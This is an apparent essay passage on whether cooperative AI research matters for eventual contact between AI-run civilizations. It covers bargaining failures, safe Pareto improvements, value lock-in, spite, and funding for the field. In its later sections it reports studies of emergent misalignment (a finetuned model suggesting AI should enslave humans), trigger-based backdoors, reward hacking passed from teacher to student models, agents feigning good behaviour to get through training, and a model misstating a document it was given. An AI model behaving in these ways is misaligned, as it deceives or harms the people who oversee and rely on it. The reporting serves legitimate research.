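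*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a related argument about AI-run industry in space. A search for galaxies with large amounts of waste heat found no clear case of one dominated by a civilization with very high energy use. This suggests that very conspicuous civilizations are rare or absent, but one that used little energy could have escaped notice. The lack of detections would then be weaker evidence against there being many expanding civilizations than against there being many visible ones.

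If quiet expansionists are already here, the 1 in 400,000 figure does not apply, because it concerns civilizations that have yet to arrive. Contact could come as soon as they chose to reveal themselves or our AI systems grew powerful enough to worry them.

### What could change the estimates

For anyone who reasons with SSA, the most useful thing to learn is whether red dwarf planets are habitable. These planets may lose their atmospheres to flares from their star, or always keep one side facing the star. According to Kipping, observations with the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have no atmosphere, while the results for a third, cooler planet are inconclusive.

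If we became certain that advanced life can arise around long-lived stars, we would again need to explain why we appeared so early, and Cook finds that SSA would then favour expanding civilizations in our future. If we learned that it cannot, most of the puzzle would disappear. Hanson and colleagues calculate that with six hard steps we would still be among the earliest 11% or so, even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. Someone who uses SIA would expect neighbours in either case.

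Finding simple life on a red dwarf planet would not show that evolution there could get through all the later steps to intelligence. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) calculates that our location around a yellow star would be only mildly surprising unless red dwarfs were more than about eight times as habitable as yellow stars. Our location would be highly surprising if a star's chance of producing intelligent life rose with several powers of its lifetime, as the hard-steps formula implies.

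It could still matter for another reason if that life began independently of ours. Sandberg and colleagues found that even with every other factor set to its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about how life begins left a 32% chance that we are alone. A second origin of life nearby would rule out many of the possibilities behind that figure.

Astronomers could also look for expanding civilizations directly. If these civilizations spread more slowly than Hanson and colleagues infer, and their territory differs only slightly from untouched space, then under the model their borders would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. Finding such an arc would show that expanding civilizations exist, and its size and distance could help us estimate when our descendants might meet them.

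## Whether advanced AI systems would avoid costly conflict without help

If the AI systems on both sides would reach a good deal anyway, even knowing that we will meet aliens would be no reason to fund cooperative AI research. In a 2022 sequence of essays for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain when technical research on conflict would achieve something that other work on AI would not.

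Cooperative AI research matters only if capable AI systems sometimes end up in conflict, either because they fail to avoid a fight that none of them wants or because at least one of them doesn't mind fighting. Aligning each system with its overseers must also be either insufficient to prevent these conflicts or unnecessary for reducing them. Otherwise, funders who worry about conflict could pay for alignment instead.

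Alignment may not be enough to prevent costly conflict, because an obedient system can still bargain badly. It might misjudge how much its overseers would give up to avoid a war, or make a threat it can't take back before consulting them. Alignment may also be unnecessary, since we could make even a disobedient system less inclined to fight. Suppose a company trains two AI security guards side by side and keeps whichever scores higher. Each guard can improve its chances by lowering the other's score, so the contest rewards spite. Scoring the guards separately would remove that reward, even if the company didn't know what goals they were learning. This would work only if done before the guards learned to behave well just to get through training.

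The case that alignment isn't enough looks stronger for a meeting with aliens. Human overseers may no longer exist by then, and aligning our own AI system doesn't change the aliens' system.

### The case that capable AI systems would make peace

Allan Dafoe, one of the founders of cooperative AI, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) If the hypothesis is true, costly conflict should disappear as AI improves, and two mature civilizations would need no help from us to avoid it.

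Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives reasons to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI systems would avoid costly conflict without help. They might overcome two of the usual causes of war, hidden information and promises that nobody believes. They could hand over copies of themselves for inspection, or jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. If all parties know the facts, can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots for anything they can't divide, there is at least one peaceful arrangement that none of them would gain by leaving.

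A reader asked how one side would know that the copy it had received was genuine. A researcher replied that the question was important and that they knew of no paper on agents reading each other's code that explained how to answer it.

### How hidden strength can cause a war

Suppose two civilizations dispute a region worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The first side thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it values war at 0.8 × 80 = 64 and demands at least that much. The second side thinks it has a 0.6 chance, so it demands at least 0.6 × 80 = 48. Together they demand 112, so no split of 100 satisfies both. If war would destroy 40 instead, they would demand 48 and 36, a total of 84, and could settle.

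More generally, if the two sides put their own chances of winning at *p* and *q*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, they can settle when

$$(p + q)(1 - d) \le 1.$$

Even very overconfident sides can settle if war would be destructive enough. If they put their own chances of winning at 0.8 and 0.6, they can settle if war would destroy at least 29% of the prize. If both are certain of winning, they can settle if it would destroy at least half.

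Sharing information can also remove the gap. The two estimates add up to more than 1 because each side knows about weapons that the other hasn't seen. Suppose both reveal everything and agree that the first side would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 48 to the first and 32 to the second, and avoiding it saves the 20 that it would have destroyed. Any split that gives the first side between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting.

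Advanced AI systems may have good reasons to reveal what they know. If strength is easy to prove, the strongest civilizations will prove it, and the next strongest will have to do the same or look weaker than they are. This continues until only the weakest have anything to gain from silence. But proving strength can expose a weakness, because a civilization that shows how its defences work may also show how to break through them.

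In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can reveal information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. One civilization could let another inspect its defences only if the other had committed not to exploit what it found. Alternatively, copies of the two civilizations' AI systems could inspect each other and send back only what a deal required. According to Clifton, agents that can do all this always have an efficient outcome available, so if agents still don't reveal information, it must be because they can't.

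Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might still fight. In the early years of advanced AI, systems that took time to become more transparent might fall behind their rivals. Early systems might also be able to start wars before they could inspect each other. Neither problem seems likely to last until a meeting hundreds of millions of years from now. The third reason is a limit on computation, which Clifton illustrates with complex civilizations in the far future. It may be impossible to summarise how willing such a civilization is to fight, so a neighbour could find out only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do. The neighbour might also be unable to check that it had received all the relevant information. The two civilizations could then keep disagreeing about the odds even if both were honest.

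### Commitments that clash

Now suppose the sharing works, and both sides know that war is worth 48 to the first and 32 to the second. Each must commit to a demand before learning the other's. The first can demand 65 or 55, and the second can demand 45 or 35. If the demands leave anything over, the two sides split it equally.

| | Second demands 45 | Second demands 35 |
|---|---|---|
| First demands 65 | War: 48, 32 | 65, 35 |
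| First demands 55 | 55, 45 | 60, 40 |

If the first side thinks there is a 30% chance that the second will demand 45, then demanding 65 is worth 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 48 = 59.9 on average. Demanding 55 is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 55 = 58.5, so the first side demands 65. If the second side has the same doubts about the first, it expects 41.1 from the higher demand and 38.5 from the lower one, so it demands 45. Their demands total 110, so they go to war even though neither was wrong about the other's strength.

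The most serious problem for the super-cooperation hypothesis is that agents may commit to incompatible demands. Clifton points out that better disclosure and more believable promises don't solve this, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could reduce the danger by also promising to try another round of bargaining if their demands clash, but they would have to think of adding that promise before making the demand.

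Some AI systems might also want to fight. Suppose each side in the example counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of *s* units to itself. The 20 units they could have shared then shrink to 20 × (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). If *s* is one half, fewer than 7 units are left, and a small misjudgement could cause a war, while if *s* is 1, nothing is left to share. Clifton thinks pure spite is quite unlikely, but milder forms could still make every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

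### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements are meant for cases like the clash of demands above, where nobody can predict how the bargaining will go. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to an expert, Alice or Bob. If only one expert sends an army to claim the desert, that expert's country gets it. If both do, the countries fight a devastating war. The governments trust their experts but can't predict what they will do.

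The governments could jointly change the instructions. Neither expert may raise an army, so the boldest move left is to send the country's leader to claim the desert. But each government rewards its expert as if two rival claims were still as bad as a war. Alice and Bob face the same choice as before, with the same rewards, and should decide in the same way. These are the results for Aliceland and Bobbesia, in that order:

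| What the experts do | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse under the new instructions in any row. In the only solution that treats the two experts alike, each would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time. The new instructions would then prevent a war that would have happened one time in 16, and raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know these odds to see that they should agree.

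The scheme also doesn't change who gets the desert when only one side claims it. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni calls such schemes unusually robust because they make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. Not needing that agreement is particularly useful for two civilizations with no common idea of fairness.

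### Why the parties might not use them

Intelligent agents might not adopt a scheme even if it would leave neither of them worse off when both adopted it. Aliceland gains from changing its instructions only if Bobbesia changes its own too. If Bobbesia keeps its army, it can invade, which gives Aliceland −5 and Bobbesia 5. Each side's change therefore has to depend on the other's, and each side has to be able to check the other's instructions.

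The scheme also fails if Bob becomes bolder once a clash is harmless. Aliceland would then lose the desert more often and be worse off than under the old instructions. Rewarding Bob as if a clash were still a war is meant to prevent this, but Aliceland has to believe that Bobbesia rewards him that way. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might undermine the other side's reasons to agree. They might also have locked in a commitment that rules the scheme out, such as a vow to answer any rival claim with a real war.

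Not every conflict allows an improvement of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the method with payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 9. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve they get 3 each. The second driver can also concede outright, which gives the first 8 and the second nothing. The two can agree on a substitute game that halves every payoff and adds 2.5:

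| | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the substitute game, when only the first player dares, the second concedes and the first pays back 3 of the 8 it wins. When both dare, a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements much more common than earlier methods had. If an outside party takes on some of the risk, as an insurer does, safe improvements are possible in almost any game where the players' total winnings aren't fixed. But two civilizations may know of no outside party, and if they can trade only information, they may have little to pay each other with.

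There is some theoretical reason to expect agents to adopt these schemes unprompted. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that adding a kind of safe Pareto improvement is in each agent's own interest if agents can read each other's decision rules and each expects not to be punished for trying. They later acknowledged a flaw in the argument and proposed a repair. Even if the repair works, the guarantee is modest. It ensures only that each side does no worse than under the deal it likes least among those that waste nothing. In the dispute over 100 units, that deal gives a side nothing, while war is worth 48 to one side and 32 to the other, so the guarantee does not rule out war. It would matter much more against a threat to torment digital minds, which the threatened side could easily find worse than giving up everything.

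The Center is not relying on agents to work this out for themselves. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test AI models for behaviour and reasoning that would hinder safe Pareto improvements.

### What is different about a meeting between civilizations

Distance makes clashing commitments more likely. Two AI systems on Earth could lock in incompatible demands in the moments before either could verify what the other had done. Between our galaxy and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away, that window would last millions of years. Contact at a border would be much faster, but the systems there may already be carrying out orders from regions where the neighbour is still unknown. The delay also helps in one way, because weapons that take thousands of years to arrive leave time to decide whether to retaliate, whereas nuclear powers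 might have only minutes.

There would also be no court or police force, and no record of how the other side had treated earlier partners. Promises need less trust when others can check them afterwards by watching what happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises of this kind, including promises to disarm. An alien civilization might be able to see that we had taken apart a weapon even if it couldn't read our AI system's code. But it would see this late, and it would have to know which of our machines were weapons.

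Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sailing boats at a modern seaside resort and might conclude that his war galleon is safe. Aliens could make the same mistake about a civilization that keeps old technology for fun. A civilization might even pretend to be weak to lure hostile neighbours into revealing themselves. If so, evidence of weakness is unreliable, and so is much of the information the two sides would need to agree on the odds of a war.

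### Whether an attack would pay

Korhonen compares the position of a suspicious alien civilization with that of the United States before the first Soviet nuclear test, when some American strategists argued for striking first. He answers the fear behind the Dark Forest Hypothesis by estimating the attacker's chance of being punished. To escape punishment, the attacker must find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no other civilization nearby that is willing to step in. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance that something goes wrong is

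$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185.$$

At 90% the chance is 34%. The attacker would also be acting on old information. Even if our galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and a strike would arrive at least 400 years after the target emitted the light that revealed it. Korhonen concludes that wars would probably be rare, even if civilizations could not communicate well enough to make peace.

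This is encouraging, but Korhonen assumes roughly rational attackers and sets aside ideological ones. He also doubts that our galaxy contains exponentially expanding civilizations, which are the ones most likely to meet others. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, replies that the most rational strategy for any civilization is to send self-replicating probes in all directions at the highest possible speed. If the probes already travel that fast, a separate strike could not reach us any sooner.

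Retaliation would also hurt a large attacker less. Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of a civilization might be enough to deter it. A single fast probe might destroy that much of a civilization on one planet, but not of one with a million galaxies.

The better reason to expect peace between large civilizations is that attacking would take too many resources. A 2026 video by 80,000 Hours considers a war between two neighbouring galaxies with equally advanced technology, under known physics. A galaxy's worth of lasers could destroy a planet without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda would be aiming at where the target was 5 million years before the beam arrives. The lasers could hit stars and planets, but would miss settlements that changed course at random. Fast projectiles could steer toward a moving target, but even at 90% of the speed of light they could give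 the defender about 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to spend thousands of years slowing down in full view.

If this is right, a prepared defender could make an attacker lose more than it could gain. The earlier formula then implies that even two very overconfident civilizations should be able to settle. The analysis is weaker for unequal civilizations. One that still kept most of its industry around stars could lose it in a first strike, and a neighbour with a billion-year lead might have weapons that nobody on Earth has imagined. The expected losses also wouldn't stop an attacker that valued the damage for its own sake. So conquest between equals looks unlikely with or without cooperative AI research, but spite, extortion and clashing commitments remain possible.

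A strong defence may not prevent waste, either. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), Robin Hanson describes how fear of a border war could use up most of a civilization's resources even if the war never came. A civilization that could move weapons to its border at about 2% of the speed of light, using few resources, could build up an overwhelming force there. It might then take all of its neighbour's territory in the roughly 100 billion years before cosmic expansion separates them for good. A neighbour that feared this would have to arm as well. Where three civilizations meet, two could join forces against the third, so skill at making agreements might help the attackers.

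Hanson's nightmare scenario requires civilizations that plan very far ahead, weapons that are easy to move but hard to convert back to peaceful use, and only a small advantage for the defender. Each civilization's government must also be strong enough to tax its distant regions, yet too weak to stop its side from fleeing or surrendering when outmatched. If these five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all five would hold one time in 32. Hanson offers the scenario as a possibility to worry about and gives no probability.

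It is still a difficult case for the super-cooperation hypothesis. Both civilizations would be better off if neither had armed, so an agreement could have prevented the waste. But Hanson points out that they would have to decide how much to arm long before they knew much about any particular neighbour. However good their AI systems were at negotiating, they would have nobody to negotiate with until they had already spent the resources.

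## Whether work done now could still matter at a meeting

Even if advanced AI systems would need help to avoid a damaging conflict between civilizations, that help could come much later, from someone much better placed to provide it than a research team in the 2020s.

### The case for leaving it to our successors

Cook raises an objection to the model's practical value. If our descendants don't meet another expanding civilization for hundreds of millions of years, their technology will probably have matured long before then, and they may have no use for anything we think about aliens today. The reader of *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* who wanted to leave the subject to a future superintelligence concluded that it has no practical importance for us unless we are already inside territory that aliens influence.

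Our successors would know far more than we do. Cook suggests that an expanding civilization might simulate the histories of many young civilizations to learn how its neighbours are likely to behave. They would also have far more time. Cooperative AI has been a named field for about six years. If a meeting is 500 million years away, a later AI system could study the problem for a thousand times as long and still have more than 99.99% of the time left. It could also study the particular neighbour it had found, while we have to prepare for every possible neighbour.

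On this view, a funder who cares about a distant meeting should help humanity build a sensible and well-meaning AI system, then let that system work out how to deal with the aliens. The team working on promises between AIs that are strangers to each other would be planning for a situation it knows too little about. Its work might save a superintelligence a little effort if it were entirely right, but it would do harm if it contained a mistake that designers built into a system nobody could change.

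This objection defeats a large part of the cosmic case. Discoveries are easy to leave for later, because any later system that aims to avoid a war will have reason to make them too. A grant can improve a meeting only by changing something that later systems would not or could not correct.

### How an early choice could last

Cook's answer is lock-in, but Cook does not explain how an AI system's values, decision theory or commitments could stay fixed for so long.

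Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The goals of human institutions change partly because members die and their successors bring other ideas. An institution run by AI systems could keep exact copies of its founding goals in many places, compare them and repair any damage.

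Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of the goals, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any century. At the end of each century, the institution restores all 11 to the version that most of them share. It can lose the goals only if at least six copies fail in the same century, which has a chance of about 4 in 10 billion. Over 100 million years, the chance is still only about 1 in 2,300. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the repair system, or a faction that rewrote every copy, could destroy the goals at once.

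Copying a goal perfectly also doesn't settle what it means. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a powerful AI system's goals may be reinterpreted as it updates itself or builds an even more powerful successor. A rule to protect people, for example, might later include digital copies of people or exclude them. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving whole minds as well as written rules. In a hard case, the institution could restart a mind that held the original values and ask what it thought.

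All this makes lock-in possible without showing how likely it is. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* helps fill that gap. Still, someone would have to want lock-in and have the power to impose it. A cautious civilization might choose to preserve very little except its willingness to keep learning, and the objection would then be almost as strong as before.

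### What a wiser successor would keep

An AI system whose goals never change could still change almost everything else about itself. If its goal is to get as many galaxies as possible, bad bargaining will lose it galaxies, so it has good reason to become better at bargaining. The traits most likely to last are those it sees no reason to change and those it has made itself unable to change.

| Trait | Would a wiser successor correct it? |
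|---|---|
| A false belief about how aliens bargain | Yes, because the mistake could cost it things it wants |
| A clumsy way of negotiating | Yes, for the same reason, unless it has committed itself to that method |
| Spite | Probably not, because harming others is one of the things it wants |
| A taste for risk | Probably not, if the gamble suits its goals |
| A binding threat or promise | It might want to, but it has given up the ability |
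| A decision theory | Unclear, because it would have to judge the new rules by the old ones |

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses spite, the most worrying of these preferences. An agent may be spiteful towards everyone, towards one group, or only towards those who seem to have wronged it. The paper focuses on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so an early influence on an AI system's preferences might last indefinitely. It also lists risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status as traits that could make conflict more likely.

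Vengefulness could stay hidden for a very long time. A group of AI agents in training might cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If this threat deters every betrayal, no agent ever carries out the punishment. Training can correct only what the agents actually do, so it never makes the punishment milder. The agents might also learn to value punishment for its own sake, if that is simpler to learn than working out when punishment is useful. They would look peaceful until someone, possibly an alien civilization, betrayed them.

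Early commitments can last for a different reason. Suppose an AI system vows never to accept less than 60% of anything a rival also claims. It makes the vow to impress competitors on Earth, but the wording covers aliens too. If a neighbouring civilization's AI system once made the same vow, neither can back down, even if both see that their demands add up to 120%. A vow that expired after a century would have avoided this.

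The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether AI models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. This work fits Cook's argument better than a general theory of bargaining does, because a superintelligence could rediscover the theory but might be unable to undo such a commitment.

Unlike a binding commitment, spite is something people could remove for as long as they controlled the AI system. The Center's researchers therefore expect work on spite to make the most difference if alignment fails. Whether a rogue AI system gets along with aliens could still matter, because the aliens might value some of the same things we do, and a war could destroy much that we would have wanted to exist. A suffering-focused funder would also care about any suffering the conflict caused, whatever either side valued.

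Reducing spite could also backfire. If our AI system is aligned and others see that it is less vengeful, they may offer it worse deals. The researchers expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know what shaped its preferences. That reason is weaker if civilizations can read each other's code.

### Whether training can shape these traits

Small choices in training can change an AI model's character in ways that nobody intended. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and published further work on it in *Nature* in 2026. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to Nature Asia, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including some suggesting that AI should enslave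 humans. It did so for about 20% of a set of such questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarizes two of the follow-up experiments. In one, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misalignment did not appear. The model's behaviour therefore depended on what the code seemed to be for as well as on the code itself. In the other, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. It then seemed normal on other questions unless they contained the trigger.

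The training examples don't have to look harmful. In a later study on the same list, a model trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. This is good evidence that training can shape a model's general character, but it also suggests that designers will struggle to predict which training choices will matter.

In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The researchers think this works because the instruction accounts for the Spanish, so training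 changes the model's general behaviour less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

Researchers at the Center later found weaknesses in it. Prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the desired trait may become weaker under ordinary prompts. Newer versions reduce these problems but don't eliminate them. An unwanted trait that disappears in ordinary use but returns in unusual circumstances would be especially worrying here, because a first meeting with aliens would be extremely unusual.

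The most relevant experiment would test for spite directly. By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had not published its study of spite and games in which one player's gain is another's loss. The study used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results more than others. In these games, training rewards a model equally for pursuing its own gain and for pursuing its opponent's loss.

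A different game could distinguish selfish models from spiteful ones. Suppose a model can choose between 5 points for each player and 4 for itself with none for the other. A selfish model takes the 5 points, while a sufficiently spiteful one gives up a point to hurt its opponent. The Center's 2026 publications include no results from the study, so we still don't know whether the training produces spiteful behaviour. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* has moved from measuring traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness toward understanding and steering how they emerge.

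The closest published result, from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), is about opportunism. Ordinary reinforcement learning among several agents made language models that had been inclined to cooperate exploit others instead. Training that took account of how the other agents were learning moved the models toward cooperation without making them easy to exploit. But an opportunist harms others only when it gains by doing so, and a wiser successor might learn that cooperation serves the same goals better. The result therefore provides little evidence about the traits most likely to last until a meeting.

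Other experiments show that an effect can easily fail to spread or persist. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models learned to cheat, including on quite different tasks, but did not become severely misaligned in other ways.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that descriptions of AI in the text used for the first and longest stage of training shape how models behave. Adding positive examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. If the effect lasted, this would be a way to influence future systems with little loss of ability.

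OpenAI's results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less encouraging. Researchers trained a model, partway through its development, on documents about misbehaving AI systems. The model became less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI systems. We can't assume that a disposition will last through thousands of successors if it can disappear before a single model is fully trained.

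### Giving AI systems a cosmic constitution

Designers could also write down the dispositions they want a system to have. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, tested whether written principles could make language models give weight to the norms of Bostrom's hypothetical cosmic host. Six imaginary delegates revised a constitution for a superintelligence. Five represented different moral views, such as Kantian and consequentialist ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. The project varied the sixth delegate's weight from 0% to 90%, then gave the resulting constitutions to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers.

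In each of 30 dilemmas from science fiction, fantasy and myth, the models had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic norms 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% of the time with the constitution that gave the cosmic host the most weight. The same constitution raised the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points, and it moved the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 mainly toward reducing suffering.

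Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the reasoning about what policy similar agents should all adopt. It moved Gemini 3 Pro even further toward the cosmic norms, by 25 points. The reasoning itself may therefore have influenced the model, not just the mention of aliens. But this constitution also lacked the other constitution's rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, which could explain some of the difference.

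The experiment shows that the same written principles can affect some models much more than others, even models from the same company. It doesn't show that any model would act on these principles at a real meeting. The models were responding to stories written by AI, and most results came from only three runs. The constitutions were in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether training could make a disposition permanent. Nobody could score the answers as right or wrong, because nobody knows whether a cosmic host exists or what it would want.

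In a discussion among three models, Gemini 3 Pro received a constitution that put the chance of a cosmic host at about 10%, but claimed that the text supported 90%. The other two models quoted the correct passage, but in one of two runs Gemini never corrected its claim. This may have been a fault in one model that Google soon retired. Even so, it shows how a locked-in founding document could survive intact while the system reading it followed something else.

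### Lasting through many generations

No experiment described here shows that a trait can persist across many generations of AI systems. The nearest evidence covers a single step and comes from IBM Research. *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that a "student" model cheated more after researchers finetuned it on the output of a "teacher" that was good at cheating. The report raises the possibility that misalignment could build up as AI systems improve themselves, but the tests did not track this over many generations.

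Even a small loss at each step can matter. If each generation keeps a fraction *r* of a trait's strength, then *r*ⁿ is left after *n* generations:

| Kept at each step | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost nothing |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

Real traits probably won't fade this smoothly. A new method of training might erase one in a single step, or make it stronger.

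The generations between now and lock-in matter most. After lock-in, the error correction that Finnveden and colleagues describe could prevent further loss, and the table would no longer apply. If lock-in came within ten generations, a trait that lost 10% of its strength each time would still have about a third left. Researchers could test this part of the argument by training a chain of models, each partly on the output of the one before, while varying the design and the other training data. They could then measure whether spite, or a remedy for it, remained in the last model.

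The date of lock-in also affects who should do the work. If lock-in is a few years away, today's researchers may be among the last who can influence what becomes permanent. If it is centuries away, the funder can leave most of the work to later researchers, who will have better tools and know much more about the systems about to be locked in.

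## What suffering-focused funders have paid for, and how neglected the field is

If lock-in may come soon, it matters who already funds research on the traits that could last. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, has funded the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and a university laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the paper about Aliceland and Bobbesia. These organisations rarely mention aliens when they explain their work in public, and most new funding for cooperative AI goes to problems on Earth.

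### Macroscopic Ventures

Macroscopic began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In May 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and that September it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help set up Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can.

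According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry from April 2026, the nonprofit made around $30 million in grants in 2025. The nonprofit's job advert *Operations Manager* gives the same figure for grants and investments combined, so the grants alone may have come to less. Another of its adverts, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, describes a team of 14 that plans to spend up to $100 million in a single year.

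That larger figure also includes investments, and Macroscopic has invested in the AI company Anthropic. The money covers AI governance, AI policy, the welfare of AI systems, cooperative AI, animal welfare, and the dangers from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people. Macroscopic does not say in the advert how much is for cooperative AI.

Macroscopic doesn't call itself suffering-focused there or in its profile on the job site Idealist (*Macroscopic Ventures*), where it says it wants a future guided by reason and compassion. People with a suffering-focused view would agree with many of its priorities, but so would plenty of others. In autumn 2026 it was working with another funder on a call for proposals worth around $10 million (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). The call is about how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, partly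 by helping those two coordinate.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk is openly devoted to reducing s-risks, and it is much smaller. According to its *Transparency* page, volunteers did all its work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. Its funders have included individual donors, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

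In its fundraising appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported a sudden shortfall. It had cut its planned budget by 30%, and its staff had taken voluntary pay cuts so the money would last six months. The Center wanted at least $750,000 to extend this to nine months, which implies it was spending about $250,000 a month. Its main goal was $2.17 million, enough to last a year and reverse some of the cuts.

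The Center on Long-Term Risk was then studying surrogate goals, races to make commitments, preferences for conflict and how language models reason about cooperation. It has since concentrated on safe Pareto improvements, which it hopes to turn into specific requests to AI companies, and on AI personas, the characters that a language model can take on. GPT-4o, for example, developed a malicious persona after training on insecure code. The Center considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure for anyone concerned about s-risks.

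Jesse Clifton stepped down as the Center's executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook, who had extended the grabby aliens model, became managing director. The Center asked donors for $400,000 to cover part of its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire one to three researchers to work on personas, another to work out when it is safe to intervene against s-risks, and a coordinator for people interested in reducing those risks. The money would also pay for computing and help keep a year's spending in reserve.

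### Grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded some work that could matter when civilizations meet. It gave Conitzer's laboratory $500,000 for 2021 to 2025. That money probably came from Macroscopic's $15 million, so counting both sums would overstate the field's total funding. The foundation also gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams". Dealing with unfamiliar partners is part of the problem that the funder's second applicant wants to solve, though Vinitsky's project concerns partners on Earth.

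A grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk may be more relevant. The Foundation helped pay for the Center's study of how training might make AI systems spiteful. The lock-in argument supports this kind of work, but the Foundation funded it as part of a programme it justifies by the needs of Earth.

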